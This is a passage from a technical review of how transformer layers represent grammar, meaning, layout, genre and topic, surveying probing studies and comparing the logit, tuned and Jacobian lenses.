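The researchers also tested whether the vectors of function words reflect the subject of the surrounding text. Claude Opus 4.8 assigned 928 medical abstracts to 15 specialties, from oncology (144 abstracts) to paediatrics (15), and a clinician checked the labels. At every layer of the two encoders, the researchers averaged the vectors of each abstract's content words and, separately, its function words. They trained a classifier to identify the specialty from each average.

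Content words revealed the specialty from the earliest layers, which is unsurprising for abstracts full of technical nouns. Accuracy was far lower for function words at first. At about layer 19 it rose sharply in both models, and more steeply for function words, which then did nearly as well as content words. In BigBird, which has 24 layers, this rise comes about four fifths of the way through. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list the values.

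By these late layers, the average of words like "the", "of" and "it" identifies a medical specialty almost as well as the average of words like "tumour". The researchers attribute this to function words taking on the meaning of the words they belong to, as "the" might in "the tumour". In ModernBERT, the determiners' neighbours changed in the same layers where function words caught up with content words.

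The timing fits this explanation, but the test can't show where the information came from, because attention could have copied it from any content word in the abstract. It would help to block attention from each determiner to its own noun and compare the result with blocking attention to an unrelated noun. The sharp rise might also have a technical cause. The classifier penalises large weights, so it can improve merely because the vectors grow. Content words improved at the same layers, so it's worth checking this by giving the vectors the same scale at every layer.

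They left the decoders out because of the causal mask, but a determiner in a decoder can still collect information from the text before it. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that text could be recovered from a single token in OPT, Phi and Llama models. They combined the token's hidden states from all layers into one vector, then trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector. Reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation, and worst from nouns.

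The vectors of function words in a decoder can therefore hold a lot of information about a document. A noun's vector may be less useful because it also has to represent the noun's own meaning. Because the method combines all the layers, it doesn't show at which layer the information appears.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such words from the input and measured the effect on test scores. Llama 3 8B scored 43.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 36.5% after they removed common function words. When they used GPT-4o to remove only the function words and punctuation it classified as unnecessary to the meaning, the score was 40.3%. Removing only articles lowered the MMLU score to 41.5% and left the score on a long-document test practically unchanged. These drops are weaker evidence than the reconstruction results, because deleting words also makes a text harder to parse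 and less like the model's training data.

### Grammar without meaning

Grammar is hard to isolate in ordinary text because a model can often guess a word's role from its meaning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing languages with nested phrases but no meaning. Their hardest language uses only the tokens 1, 2 and 3. Its grammar replaces a single starting symbol with two or three others, then replaces each of those in the same way, until only tokens remain after six rounds. Most strings are about 200 to 350 tokens long.

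For example, the symbol 10 can become 7 9 9. If 7 then becomes 3 2 2 and each 9 becomes 1 1, the result is 3 2 2 1 1 1 1. A parser can't work out the structure from neighbouring tokens alone, because 1 1 can be a complete phrase or the end of the phrase 3 1 1.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer decoders of the size of GPT-2 small to predict the next token, without showing them the rules. They then trained linear probes on the final layer to identify the phrases of different sizes that each token belongs to. They compared two decoders with DeBERTa, an encoder, and with an untrained model. One of the decoders used GPT-2's original position vectors, while the other, like DeBERTa, used the distance between tokens. These are the probe accuracies for the hardest language:

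| Tokens in the phrase | Decoder, original positions | Decoder, distances | DeBERTa | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| 4–9 | 97.6% | 97.5% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| 8–27 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| 16–81 | 88.4% | 92.9% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| 32–243 | 85.9% | 93.5% | 77.5% | 68.6% |

The decoders had learned much of the nested structure just from predicting tokens. DeBERTa, an encoder, did as well or better on the small phrases but worse on the largest ones. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest it did worse on those because an encoder learns by filling in missing tokens, which often takes only the nearest twenty or so tokens.

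These probes could use the hidden states of the entire string. In a second test, they could use only those of a phrase's last token and the tokens directly next to it, and they still identified the phrase accurately in the decoders. A decoder therefore stores a phrase's structure where the phrase ends, just as it can represent the whole of "the old bank" only at "bank". In DeBERTa, the probes could not identify the large phrases this way.

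Probes can identify large phrases only in deeper layers. Large phrases also become identifiable later in training than small ones. After 2,500 training steps, probes on the decoder with original positions identified the smallest phrases with 99.5% accuracy, but the largest with only 68.7%, about the same as in the untrained model. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) develops a theory of how networks learn grammars of this kind.

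The attention patterns suggest how the decoder builds larger phrases from smaller ones. Tokens at the end of a phrase give extra attention to the ends of the nearest earlier phrases. If one phrase ends at token 40 and the next ends at token 60, the model can combine them at token 60 by reading the result stored at token 40. This closely resembles dynamic programming, a standard parsing method that solves short stretches first and reuses the results for longer ones. But probes and attention patterns don't prove that the model uses this method to choose its next token. Researchers could test this by changing the stored phrase at token 40 and checking whether the predictions after token 60 change to match.

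Grammar may take fewer layers to resolve in ordinary text than in the artificial strings. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from a collection of parsed English sentences. Those sentences averaged 28 tokens and were much less ambiguous than the artificial strings.

### Does syntax come before meaning?

A model processes syntax before meaning only for some kinds of syntax and meaning. The broader claim that syntax always comes first is the best-known claim about layer depth, and it dates to the 2019 BERT study by Tenney and colleagues.

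One problem is that the tasks in that study differed in how far apart the relevant words were. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated seven of the tasks on the 12-layer BERT and sorted the examples by that distance. For each task they calculated an average layer, weighting each layer by how much adding it improved the probe's score. If layer 3 and layer 9 each add 10 points and the others add nothing, the average layer is 6.

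For most tasks involving two related words or phrases, examples that covered longer distances had a later average layer. Differences in distance can therefore reverse the apparent order of two tasks. At every distance, grammatical dependencies had an earlier average layer than named entities (such as people and places). But when the dependencies covered at least nine tokens and the entities only three to five, the dependencies appeared to come later. By varying the mix of distances, Slobodkin and colleagues could put the seven tasks into 196 of the 5,040 possible orders. That share is small, so the tasks do differ, but a single ranking depends heavily on the test sentences.

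The results on artificial languages suggest the same thing. All the structure in these languages is grammatical, yet small phrases become readable at earlier layers than large ones. Models may therefore appear to process syntax before meaning largely because they process short-distance relations before long-distance ones.

"Meaning" can refer to the meaning of a single word, its sense in context or the meaning of a whole sentence. The meanings of individual words are partly available from the start, which is why content words reveal a medical specialty in the earliest layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found a similar pattern when they probed 25 models for a word's dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense). In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers and less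 accurately in later ones. Accuracy for inflection stayed close to 90% or above throughout. In Turkish, accuracy for the dictionary form fell from 95% to 25%.

So a word's identity is easiest to read in the first layers, while this kind of grammatical information remains readable in all of them. The early scores for dictionary forms don't show an understanding of meaning, however, because probes did almost as well when Li and Subramani gave each written form a random label. For inflection, probes were 40 to 60 percentage points more accurate with the real labels than with random ones. The medical test is better evidence that early layers contain lexical meaning, since its classifier had to identify the subjects of abstracts it had not seen.

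The sense of an ambiguous word, such as "bank", depends on context, so it emerges in later layers. In the small decoders that Pandey and colleagues studied, the two senses began to separate about 20% to 25% of the way through the layers.

The traditional claim best fits the meaning of whole sentences. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied this kind of meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters, far more than most models in this field of research have. They used about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". No sentence had more than ten words.

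They compared the original sentences with their partners by calculating the information imbalance in both directions. Their similarity score is 1 minus the average of the two, so 0 means no relation and 1 means the nearest neighbours match exactly.

For sentences with the same grammar, the score was above 0.7 at every layer when the last six token vectors were joined end to end. Averaging the vectors, which discards their order, lowered the score, but it stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, the score was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. The smaller Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B gave broadly similar results, though in Gemma the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped.

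This is good evidence that sentence meaning takes shape later than basic grammatical information, but the syntax test was much easier than the meaning test. A sentence's parts of speech can largely be identified from its individual words, since "the" is a determiner and "inn" is a noun in almost any sentence. A model can therefore place sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech close together without working out how their words combine. Paraphrases use different words in a different order, so the model has to combine the words to match them. A fairer comparison would use the same words in both tests and vary only how they relate to each other.

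Acevedo and colleagues also tried to separate grammar from meaning within the sentence vectors. They estimated a sentence's grammatical direction by averaging other sentences with the same parts of speech, and its direction of meaning by averaging its translations into six languages. They then removed one direction at a time and tested two tasks:

| Direction removed | Sequence of parts of speech identified | Correct paraphrase among the three closest |
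|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Grammar | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |

These scores are from the best layer for each task. Removing meaning did not affect the recognition of grammar. Removing grammar made paraphrases slightly easier to find but less similar in the neighbourhood test, especially in the central layers, so it is unclear how much the representation of a sentence's meaning depends on its grammar. The remaining 66% is also evidence that subtracting one direction leaves much of the meaning in place.

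## When layout, genre and topic become readable

Two recipes for onion soup and a news report about onion soup share a topic, but only the recipes share a genre. If one recipe is a numbered list and the other a single paragraph, they differ in layout. In real collections of text, these properties are often correlated, so a probe trained to detect one can succeed by detecting another. Vocabulary is also a problem, because words like "simmer" and "tablespoon" suggest a recipe before any layer has run.

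### Position and sentence boundaries in encoders

How much layout a model represents depends heavily on how it encodes word order. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained four six-layer encoders on about 22 billion tokens of web text:

- The absolute model adds a learned position vector to each embedding, as BERT does.
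- The rotary model uses position only inside attention, where it rotates the queries and keys, as Llama does.
- The relative model also uses position only inside attention, where it adds a learned number that depends on the distance between two tokens.
- The split model keeps 48 numbers for position apart from 720 for meaning, and predicts missing words from the 720 alone.

They then joined Wikipedia texts into 500 documents of 512 tokens, trained linear probes on 400 of them and tested the probes on the other 100. For each token, the probes had to predict its position in the document, the number of its segment, and its place within that segment. A new segment starts after a newline or the punctuation at the end of a sentence. Place runs from 0 at the start of a segment to 1 at the end, so the sixth token of an 11-token sentence has a value of 0.5. The scores are R², the share of the variation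 that the probe predicts:

| Property | Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in document | Absolute | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| | Rotary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| | Relative | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| | Split | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | not tested |
| Segment number | Absolute | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| | Rotary | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
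| | Relative | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| | Split | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Place within segment | Absolute | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| | Rotary | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| | Relative | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| | Split | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.73 | not tested |

The scores for segment number follow the scores for position almost exactly, so the high scores of two models may not mean that they represent document structure. Later tokens are in later segments, so a probe that can read a token's position can also estimate its segment. If every sentence had 20 tokens, position alone would give an R² above 0.99. A score of 0.94 therefore doesn't show that a model has found the sentence boundaries.

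The split model provides better evidence. When Lequeu and colleagues plotted its 48 positional numbers with PCA, tokens from the same sentence formed clusters, which became more distinct from layer to layer. The learned position vectors vary smoothly along the document, so the gaps between sentences must come from the layers. The clusters did not form in a version whose feed-forward blocks processed position and meaning separately. This suggests the feed-forward blocks create them by combining a token's position with its content, such as a full stop or a newline. However, the evidence for the clusters is visual, with no measure of how far apart they are.

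Place within a segment, by contrast, becomes readable in all four models at layer 1. In the split model, it can be read almost entirely from the 720 numbers for meaning (the probe scores 0.73 on these at layer 4, against 0.06 on the positional numbers). Nearby words and punctuation apparently provide enough information to determine it.

The absolute model loses most of its positional information in the last layer. Lequeu and colleagues traced this to the training task by training another split model that predicts missing words from all 768 numbers. Its positional scores were similar up to layer 4 but fell sharply at layer 5. An analysis of layout that uses only the final layer could therefore miss information that was still present in the layer before.

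All four models are small encoders with a limit of 512 tokens. The rotary model's low scores may not hold for Llama, because Llama is a decoder and its causal mask gives later tokens more context than earlier ones, which is a clue to their position.

### Paragraph breaks in decoders

Small decoders without a special signal for paragraphs represent paragraph boundaries only weakly. Xiang (2026), in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, trained eight-layer models from scratch and used probes to predict whether each token was in the same paragraph as the one before it. Because boundaries are rare, Xiang averaged the accuracy for boundaries and non-boundaries, which makes 0.5 the chance level. In an ordinary model, the score was 0.60 at the first layer and rose by the last layer to 0.61 on Wikipedia and 0.68 on web text and Python code.

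Another version received the number of each token's paragraph as an extra position signal and scored 0.85 to 0.95 at the last layer. But a control that received randomly placed boundaries scored 0.82 on Wikipedia and 0.91 on web text. The true paragraph numbers gave a consistent advantage only on code. These are also weak language models. Even with the true paragraph numbers, the loss on Wikipedia was 5.41, equivalent to choosing among about 220 equally likely tokens.

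Larger decoders store information about the next paragraph at the paragraph break. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They saved one token's hidden states from all layers, inserted them into an otherwise empty context and let the model continue writing. They then used an embedding model to compare the generated text with the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 for the blank-line token and 0.65 for tokens after it.

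The blank-line token mostly holds the general subject. In an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a trained linear map converted this token's hidden states into a vector that a separate decoder could turn back into text. The decoded text was at least in a related subject area in 76% of cases, compared with 4% for text written without any context. Only 3% of the decoded texts shared details with some supporting facts.

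To find the layers responsible, Pochinkov and colleagues asked a model for a paragraph on house cleaning followed by one on either kidney disease or monster trucks. They combined the blank-line token's lower-layer activations from one version with its upper-layer activations from the other, and varied the layer at which they switched. Layers 0 to 25 of 42 had little effect on which topic the model wrote about. Layers 25 to 35, roughly 60% to 80% of the way through the network, had the most. The experiment used only one pair of topics, both named in the prompts. It also shows where the topic passes from the break to later tokens, which may be deeper than the first layer at which a probe could detect it.

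### What the words alone reveal

An average at layer 0 is little more than a list of the text's words, but that is often enough to identify the genre or topic, as it was with the medical abstracts. High accuracy at an early layer may therefore come from the words alone rather than from anything the model has computed, so the useful measure is how much accuracy the later layers add.

Two studies of other properties show how large the contribution of the words can be. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to sort descriptions by emotion, with ten emotions to choose from:

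| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier using weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe on layer 11 is 53.6 percentage points above chance, and the embeddings account for 44.5 of those points. Without the two lexical baselines, all 53.6 would seem to come from the layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes sorted questions into six levels of difficulty with 90% accuracy, while a classifier based on word counts reached 73%.

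Shuffled labels are a much weaker control than word counts. They show whether a probe can score well by fitting noise, but a probe that relies entirely on vocabulary will pass this test. For properties of single words, a stricter version gives each word a fixed random label. Li and Subramani used this version, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses it for parts of speech. It doesn't work for whole documents, because each document normally appears only once, so a probe can't reuse a memorised label.

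Length is another cue, because an attention sink contributes more to the average over a short text. A probe could therefore separate chat messages from encyclopedia articles by length alone, especially in the middle layers.

### Genre in Mistral-7B

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used two collections of text for their genre probes. For the first, they wrote 68 prompts, such as requests for a tale or a piece of code, and used Mistral-7B-Instruct to generate similar ones, for a total of 669. The same model then wrote a text of up to 500 tokens for each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo divided the texts into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled them, and human reviewers removed chunks with wrong labels. This left 3,914 chunks, including 1,159 of instructions, 699 of explanation, 548 of speech, 542 of narrative and 290 of code.

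The second collection was CORE, a corpus of web pages that people had sorted by genre. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues merged its fine categories into eight and gave each text a single label. The merged categories ranged in size from 6,992 news reports to 214 sets of instructions.

The researchers ran every text through Mistral-7B and averaged the token vectors at each layer. They trained a range of standard classifiers on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all genres and so gives a rare genre as much weight as a common one. The best score was 0.98 on the generated chunks and 0.71 on CORE. Scores rose with depth, though the paper shows the values for individual layers only as curves. Larger vectors in later layers can't explain the rise, because the researchers had scaled every coordinate to the same variance.

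The gap between 0.98 and 0.71 probably reflects the data more than the model. Code is easy to tell from speech, while an opinion web page can closely resemble a persuasive one. The generated chunks may also have made the test too easy because several often come from one text, and the paper describes no rule to keep them together in either the training or the test set. A probe could then recognise the text from a chunk it was trained on, for instance by a character's name.

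As a baseline, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same classifiers on a copy of Mistral with random weights. These classifiers scored lower on both collections but still above chance, as one would expect from the differences in vocabulary. In an informal account of the experiment, the team calls the gap between the trained and random models surprisingly small and suspects that the classifiers relied more on spurious correlations than on meaning.

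A classifier could also do better on the trained model than on the random copy because of the embeddings alone, since training has already made the embeddings of related words similar at layer 0. Comparing each layer with the trained model's own embeddings would be a stricter test of whether the layers contribute. Accuracy on genre rises with depth, which suggests that the layers account for at least part of that result.

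### Varying topic and format separately

The best way to separate genre from topic is to write about every topic in every genre. If a probe learns to recognise poems from examples about the sea and still recognises poems about taxes, it isn't relying on words about the sea. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) used this design, having models write about a range of topics as a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log. It measured how uncertain the model's next-word prediction was at each layer. A classifier reliably identified the format from the resulting curves. Because the classifier used the curve over all layers, the result does not show at which layer the format becomes readable.

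Form can also affect the distances between texts more than content does, even at the last layer. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier* (2026) wrote the same logic problems in 15 forms and gave them to Qwen3-32B. In the averaged vectors from layer 64, the problems formed 15 clusters, one for each form. The paper attributes 96.8% of the variance to form and 3.2% to logical content. These shares add up to 100%, so one of them must include any interaction between form and content.

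A probe might still recover the content from a 3.2% share, but a problem's nearest neighbours will be other problems in the same form. The problems were also all of one type, so their content varied less than that of ordinary documents. Vasilenko's identity documents gave a more balanced result, since paraphrases stayed closer together than documents with the same headings but different content.

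Many studies of subject matter can't separate topic from format because each subject comes from its own dataset. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) tracked the standard deviation of hidden states across layers for questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, and found that the curves diverged in deeper layers. But the medical, legal and mathematics questions each came from a different collection with its own layout. Hidden states also grow with depth, which alone would widen any gap between the curves.

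In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32, but each kind came from a different dataset, and probes also identified the dataset with 100% accuracy. After the researchers removed everything a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. The paper concludes that the separation was entirely due to format. That conclusion is too strong, because removing the differences between datasets also removed any differences between the kinds of reasoning, so the data can't show which the probes had detected.

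When the texts come from a single source, how well hidden states separate topics seems to change little in the second half of a network. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) used hidden states from a 0.3-billion-parameter ERNIE model to group posts from 20 online newsgroups by topic. Purity, which measures how well the groups match the newsgroups, was 0.501 with the middle layer, 0.512 with a layer about three quarters of the way through and 0.520 with the last layer. Odonnat and colleagues also found the middle layer slightly worse than the last one for news topics. Neither result shows that a model determines a document's topic at a particular layer.

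### From objects to analogies in Llama

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested whether information that requires more words becomes readable at deeper layers. The texts were only a few words long. Bogdan trained classifiers on each layer of Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers:

| What the classifier had to find | Example | Layers with the best scores |
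|---|---|---|
| A property of one object | Whether an apple is edible | 2 to 7 |
| A relation between two objects | Whether a deer eats leaves | 8 to 12 |
| Whether an analogy is valid | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10 to 15 |

In the hardest test, the invalid analogies had only their last two words swapped. Each half still contained a related pair, and only the comparison between the halves was wrong. The peaks for relations and analogies overlap, so the step from one object to two is clearer than the step from two to four.

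To imitate a longer document, Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after each text and trained the classifiers on the vector of the filler's last word. The best layers moved deeper for all the properties. Filler *before* the text had almost no effect on accuracy, so the shift depends on the distance between the text and the word that the classifier uses, rather than on total length. The last word was the same every time, which also removes the advantage of vocabulary at layer 0, so any success must come from information that attention carried forward.

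However, this doesn't show that deep layers represent the document more abstractly. Attention could just have copied "apple" to the end of the text, and a classifier could then identify it as edible. Bogdan similarly notes that deep layers hold narrow facts from far back in the text as well as document-wide information.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies in the short texts were unexpectedly easiest to read in two separate ranges, layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33. All four experiments on relations and analogies had this double peak. It was clearest in the outputs that attention and feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream, so the dip between the peaks does not mean that the model lost the information.

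The large model's later peak lies at 31% to 41% of depth, close to the small model's single peak for relations (29% to 43%), while the extra peak comes at 15% to 20%. Bogdan suggests that the large model may first analyse short phrases and later update that analysis with information from the wider context. Bogdan supports this by noting that texts followed by filler were most readable around layer 35, near the second peak, but calls the explanation speculative. Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but the large model had also received instruction training, which could be the cause instead.

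In the back half of the large model, the accuracy of the attention outputs alternated between high and low from one layer to the next. The same layers tended to be high or low in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.06 in the small model. This is better evidence of a real pattern than the autocorrelation of the changes in accuracy, which averaged −0.33. A negative autocorrelation means that a fall tended to follow a rise, but random noise would also produce one, since the differences between successive random numbers have an autocorrelation of −0.5.

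### Relations between sentences

A document also depends on how its sentences relate, for example when one gives the cause of another. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, tested 23 decoders on 17 such relations, using real texts in 13 languages. Their probes used attention weights instead of hidden states, taking from each attention head the largest weight within each of the two passages and the largest between them. With all layers combined, the best model's probe reached about 58% accuracy, roughly 10 points above a system trained specifically for this task.

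The layer-by-layer results come only from Aya-23-35B, a 40-layer model. The probe's accuracy at identifying how two passages relate rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. It later fell by 5 to 10% for most European languages and by almost half for Turkish and Thai. Relations that organise a text, such as lists, and those that manage its topic were most readable around layers 5 to 15, while contrasts peaked at layers 10 to 20. Vocabulary is a confound here too, because a probe may succeed by detecting a word like "because" or "however", even if the model has not compared what the two passages mean.

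Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, tested which parts of a model use such a relation. They gave GPT-2 medium a sentence such as "Bob is hungry" and two possible continuations, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". The correct choice depends on whether the connecting word is "so" or "but". They fine-tuned the model for this task, and it chose correctly about 80% of the time. They then ran it with one connecting word while copying in selected internal signals from a run with the other.

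About 200 connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks were enough to restore roughly 90% of the original preference. In the lower layers, the important connections also served simpler features such as negation and synonyms. The connections specific to relations between sentences ran mostly from layers 8 to 16 into layers 10 to 20 of the model's 24 layers. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the connections changed the model's choice. But it comes from a small model tested on pairs of short clauses, not on documents with several sections.

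### Does an early probe work at later layers?

One way to test what a successful early-layer probe has found is to apply it unchanged to later layers. Shou and Guan (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, a study of jealousy with eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They had Gemini 3 Pro generate 200 pairs of short scenes for each factor they studied, then screened the pairs by hand. The scenes in each pair had the same setting, relationship and sentence structure. In one pair, the narrator sings badly at a talent show, and the next performer impresses the audience in one scene but also fails in the other.

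Shou and Guan followed each scene with a prompt to rate the factor as high or low. They took the model's hidden state just before the answer and calculated the average difference between the high and low scenes. They then checked, on new pairs, whether the high scene's hidden state lay further along this direction than the low scene's. Accuracy fluctuated in the early layers and approached 100% in the middle and late ones. For some factors, accuracy also peaked in the first few layers, but directions from those layers worked poorly in later ones. Shou and Guan suggest that the early peaks came from superficial cues such as sentence length.

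That is plausible, but a probe can also fail to transfer because a later layer stores the same information in a different direction. Suppose one layer stores a text's topic in its first coordinate, with 1 for sport and −1 for politics, and a later layer stores the same numbers in its second coordinate. A probe that reads the first coordinate would fail at the later layer, although the topic is just as readable there. Such rotations occur in GPT-2 medium, where the leading directions turn a little at every layer.

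A probe trained on one layer may work on another without detecting meaning. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers have added unless a later layer cancels it, so a direction that encodes length could work at every depth. A more direct test is to keep the layer the same and use texts of equal length with similar words. If the probe still works, those cues can't explain its success.

The matched pairs in the jealousy study partly do this, and Shou and Guan also used the day of the events, Tuesday or Thursday, as a placebo. Adding the directions for the relevant factors to the hidden states changed the models' jealousy ratings, but adding the weekday direction hardly changed them. This makes it unlikely that just any change to the hidden states would have had the same effect.

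The near-perfect accuracy in the late layers is less impressive than it looks, because a late probe could be detecting the model's answer. Shou and Guan kept only the pairs that the model had rated correctly, and they measured the hidden state immediately before the model produced "High" or "Low".

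## How late layers turn a representation into a prediction

A decoder uses the hidden state from its last layer only to predict the next token. It rescales the state and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W norm(h(L)))

Here W is the output matrix, norm is the final rescaling, and h(L) is the state after the last of L layers.

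Later words cannot use the last layer's output, because attention reads from the layer below and no layer comes after the last one. If the final vector for word 500 still contains the document's subject, that information is useful only if it helps to predict word 501. To use the subject again at word 510, the model has to get it from an earlier layer. Training therefore rewards the last layers for improving the next prediction, not for keeping a description of the document.

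A recipe and a contract that both stop just before the word "the" need final states that give "the" a high score, even if they have little else in common. Two neighbouring words in the recipe usually need final states that predict different words. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, found that in all six decoders they tested, final states with the same most likely next word were closer together, on average, than those with different ones. The shift from representing the text to predicting the next word probably explains why the last layer gives weaker embeddings, and it may contribute to the large last-layer errors in linear models of the shared path.

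### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens translates a hidden state from an earlier layer into a ranked list of words. The simplest one, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the output step directly:

logit lens = softmax(W norm(h(l)))

The logit lens works fairly well in late layers, where the state is already close to its final form. It can fail in earlier layers, just as a probe trained on one layer can fail on another, because the same information may lie along a different direction. If a middle layer stores "Mars" along the direction that W maps to "red", the logit lens wrongly shows "red". Converting the state to the final layer's directions first would give "Mars".

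Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, learned a correction of this kind for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

The tuned lens leaves the model unchanged and uses a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l), which are trained to bring the lens's prediction at layer l as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

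However, a lens can match the final prediction without showing what the state contains. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared the lenses on the company's Claude models. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens did better than the logit lens almost entirely because of b(l). This vector is the same for every text, so almost none of the improvement came from what the model had computed about the text.

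### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a third lens, which uses the effect of a small nudge. If raising the first coordinate of a state at layer l by 0.01 raises the second coordinate of the final state by 0.02, the corresponding entry of the Jacobian matrix is 2. They average this matrix over many texts:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Jacobian lens = softmax(W norm(J(l) h(l)))

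Here t is the token they nudge, and t′ is the same token or any later one. They average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the word lists. They suggest the last layer mostly calibrates the next prediction and contains less meaning.

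*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains why the Jacobian lens and the tuned lens can give different words for the same state. Suppose the model usually predicts "red" when it has identified Mars. The tuned lens can learn to translate "Mars" into "red" before the later layers have worked out the colour. The Jacobian lens measures what a slightly stronger "Mars" would make the model more likely to say, averaged over many texts. Such a small change triggers little further reasoning, so this lens tends to give "Mars" itself.

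Gurnee and colleagues applied all three lenses to a prompt for which the model had to infer "Mars" before answering "red". These are the top words at each depth, as a percentage of the layers:

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 38% to 58% | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | red | color |
| Above 58% | Mars, then red | red | Mars, then red |
| Last few layers | red | red | red |

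They also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts that required the model to compute a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found this word most reliably in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions but large for tasks such as rhyming and arithmetic. According to the review, most of the advantage in these tests comes from including later tokens, since versions limited to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

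Of the three lenses, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the actual next token through most of the network, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. The tuned lens is therefore better for guessing the output early, but the Jacobian lens is better for finding intermediate steps. In informal tests on open models, the Jacobian lens picked out "Paris" many layers before the logit lens did in four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, but in GPT-2 it ranked correct answers lower than the logit lens did at every layer tested.

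### What the middle layers of Claude hold

Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens to divide Sonnet 4.5's layers into three ranges. In roughly the first third, the lens shows mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of depth, it shows concepts that are often neither in the text nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, it shows the next token.

In one test, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed words such as "fruit" and "thinking" at intermediate layers, and "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers, the lens showed "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

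The same difference appeared in ordinary text. In the middle layers, one concept often stayed at the top of the list over several neighbouring tokens, but this persistence fell towards chance in the last layers. A document's subject should therefore be easier to follow from word to word in the middle layers than in the last ones.

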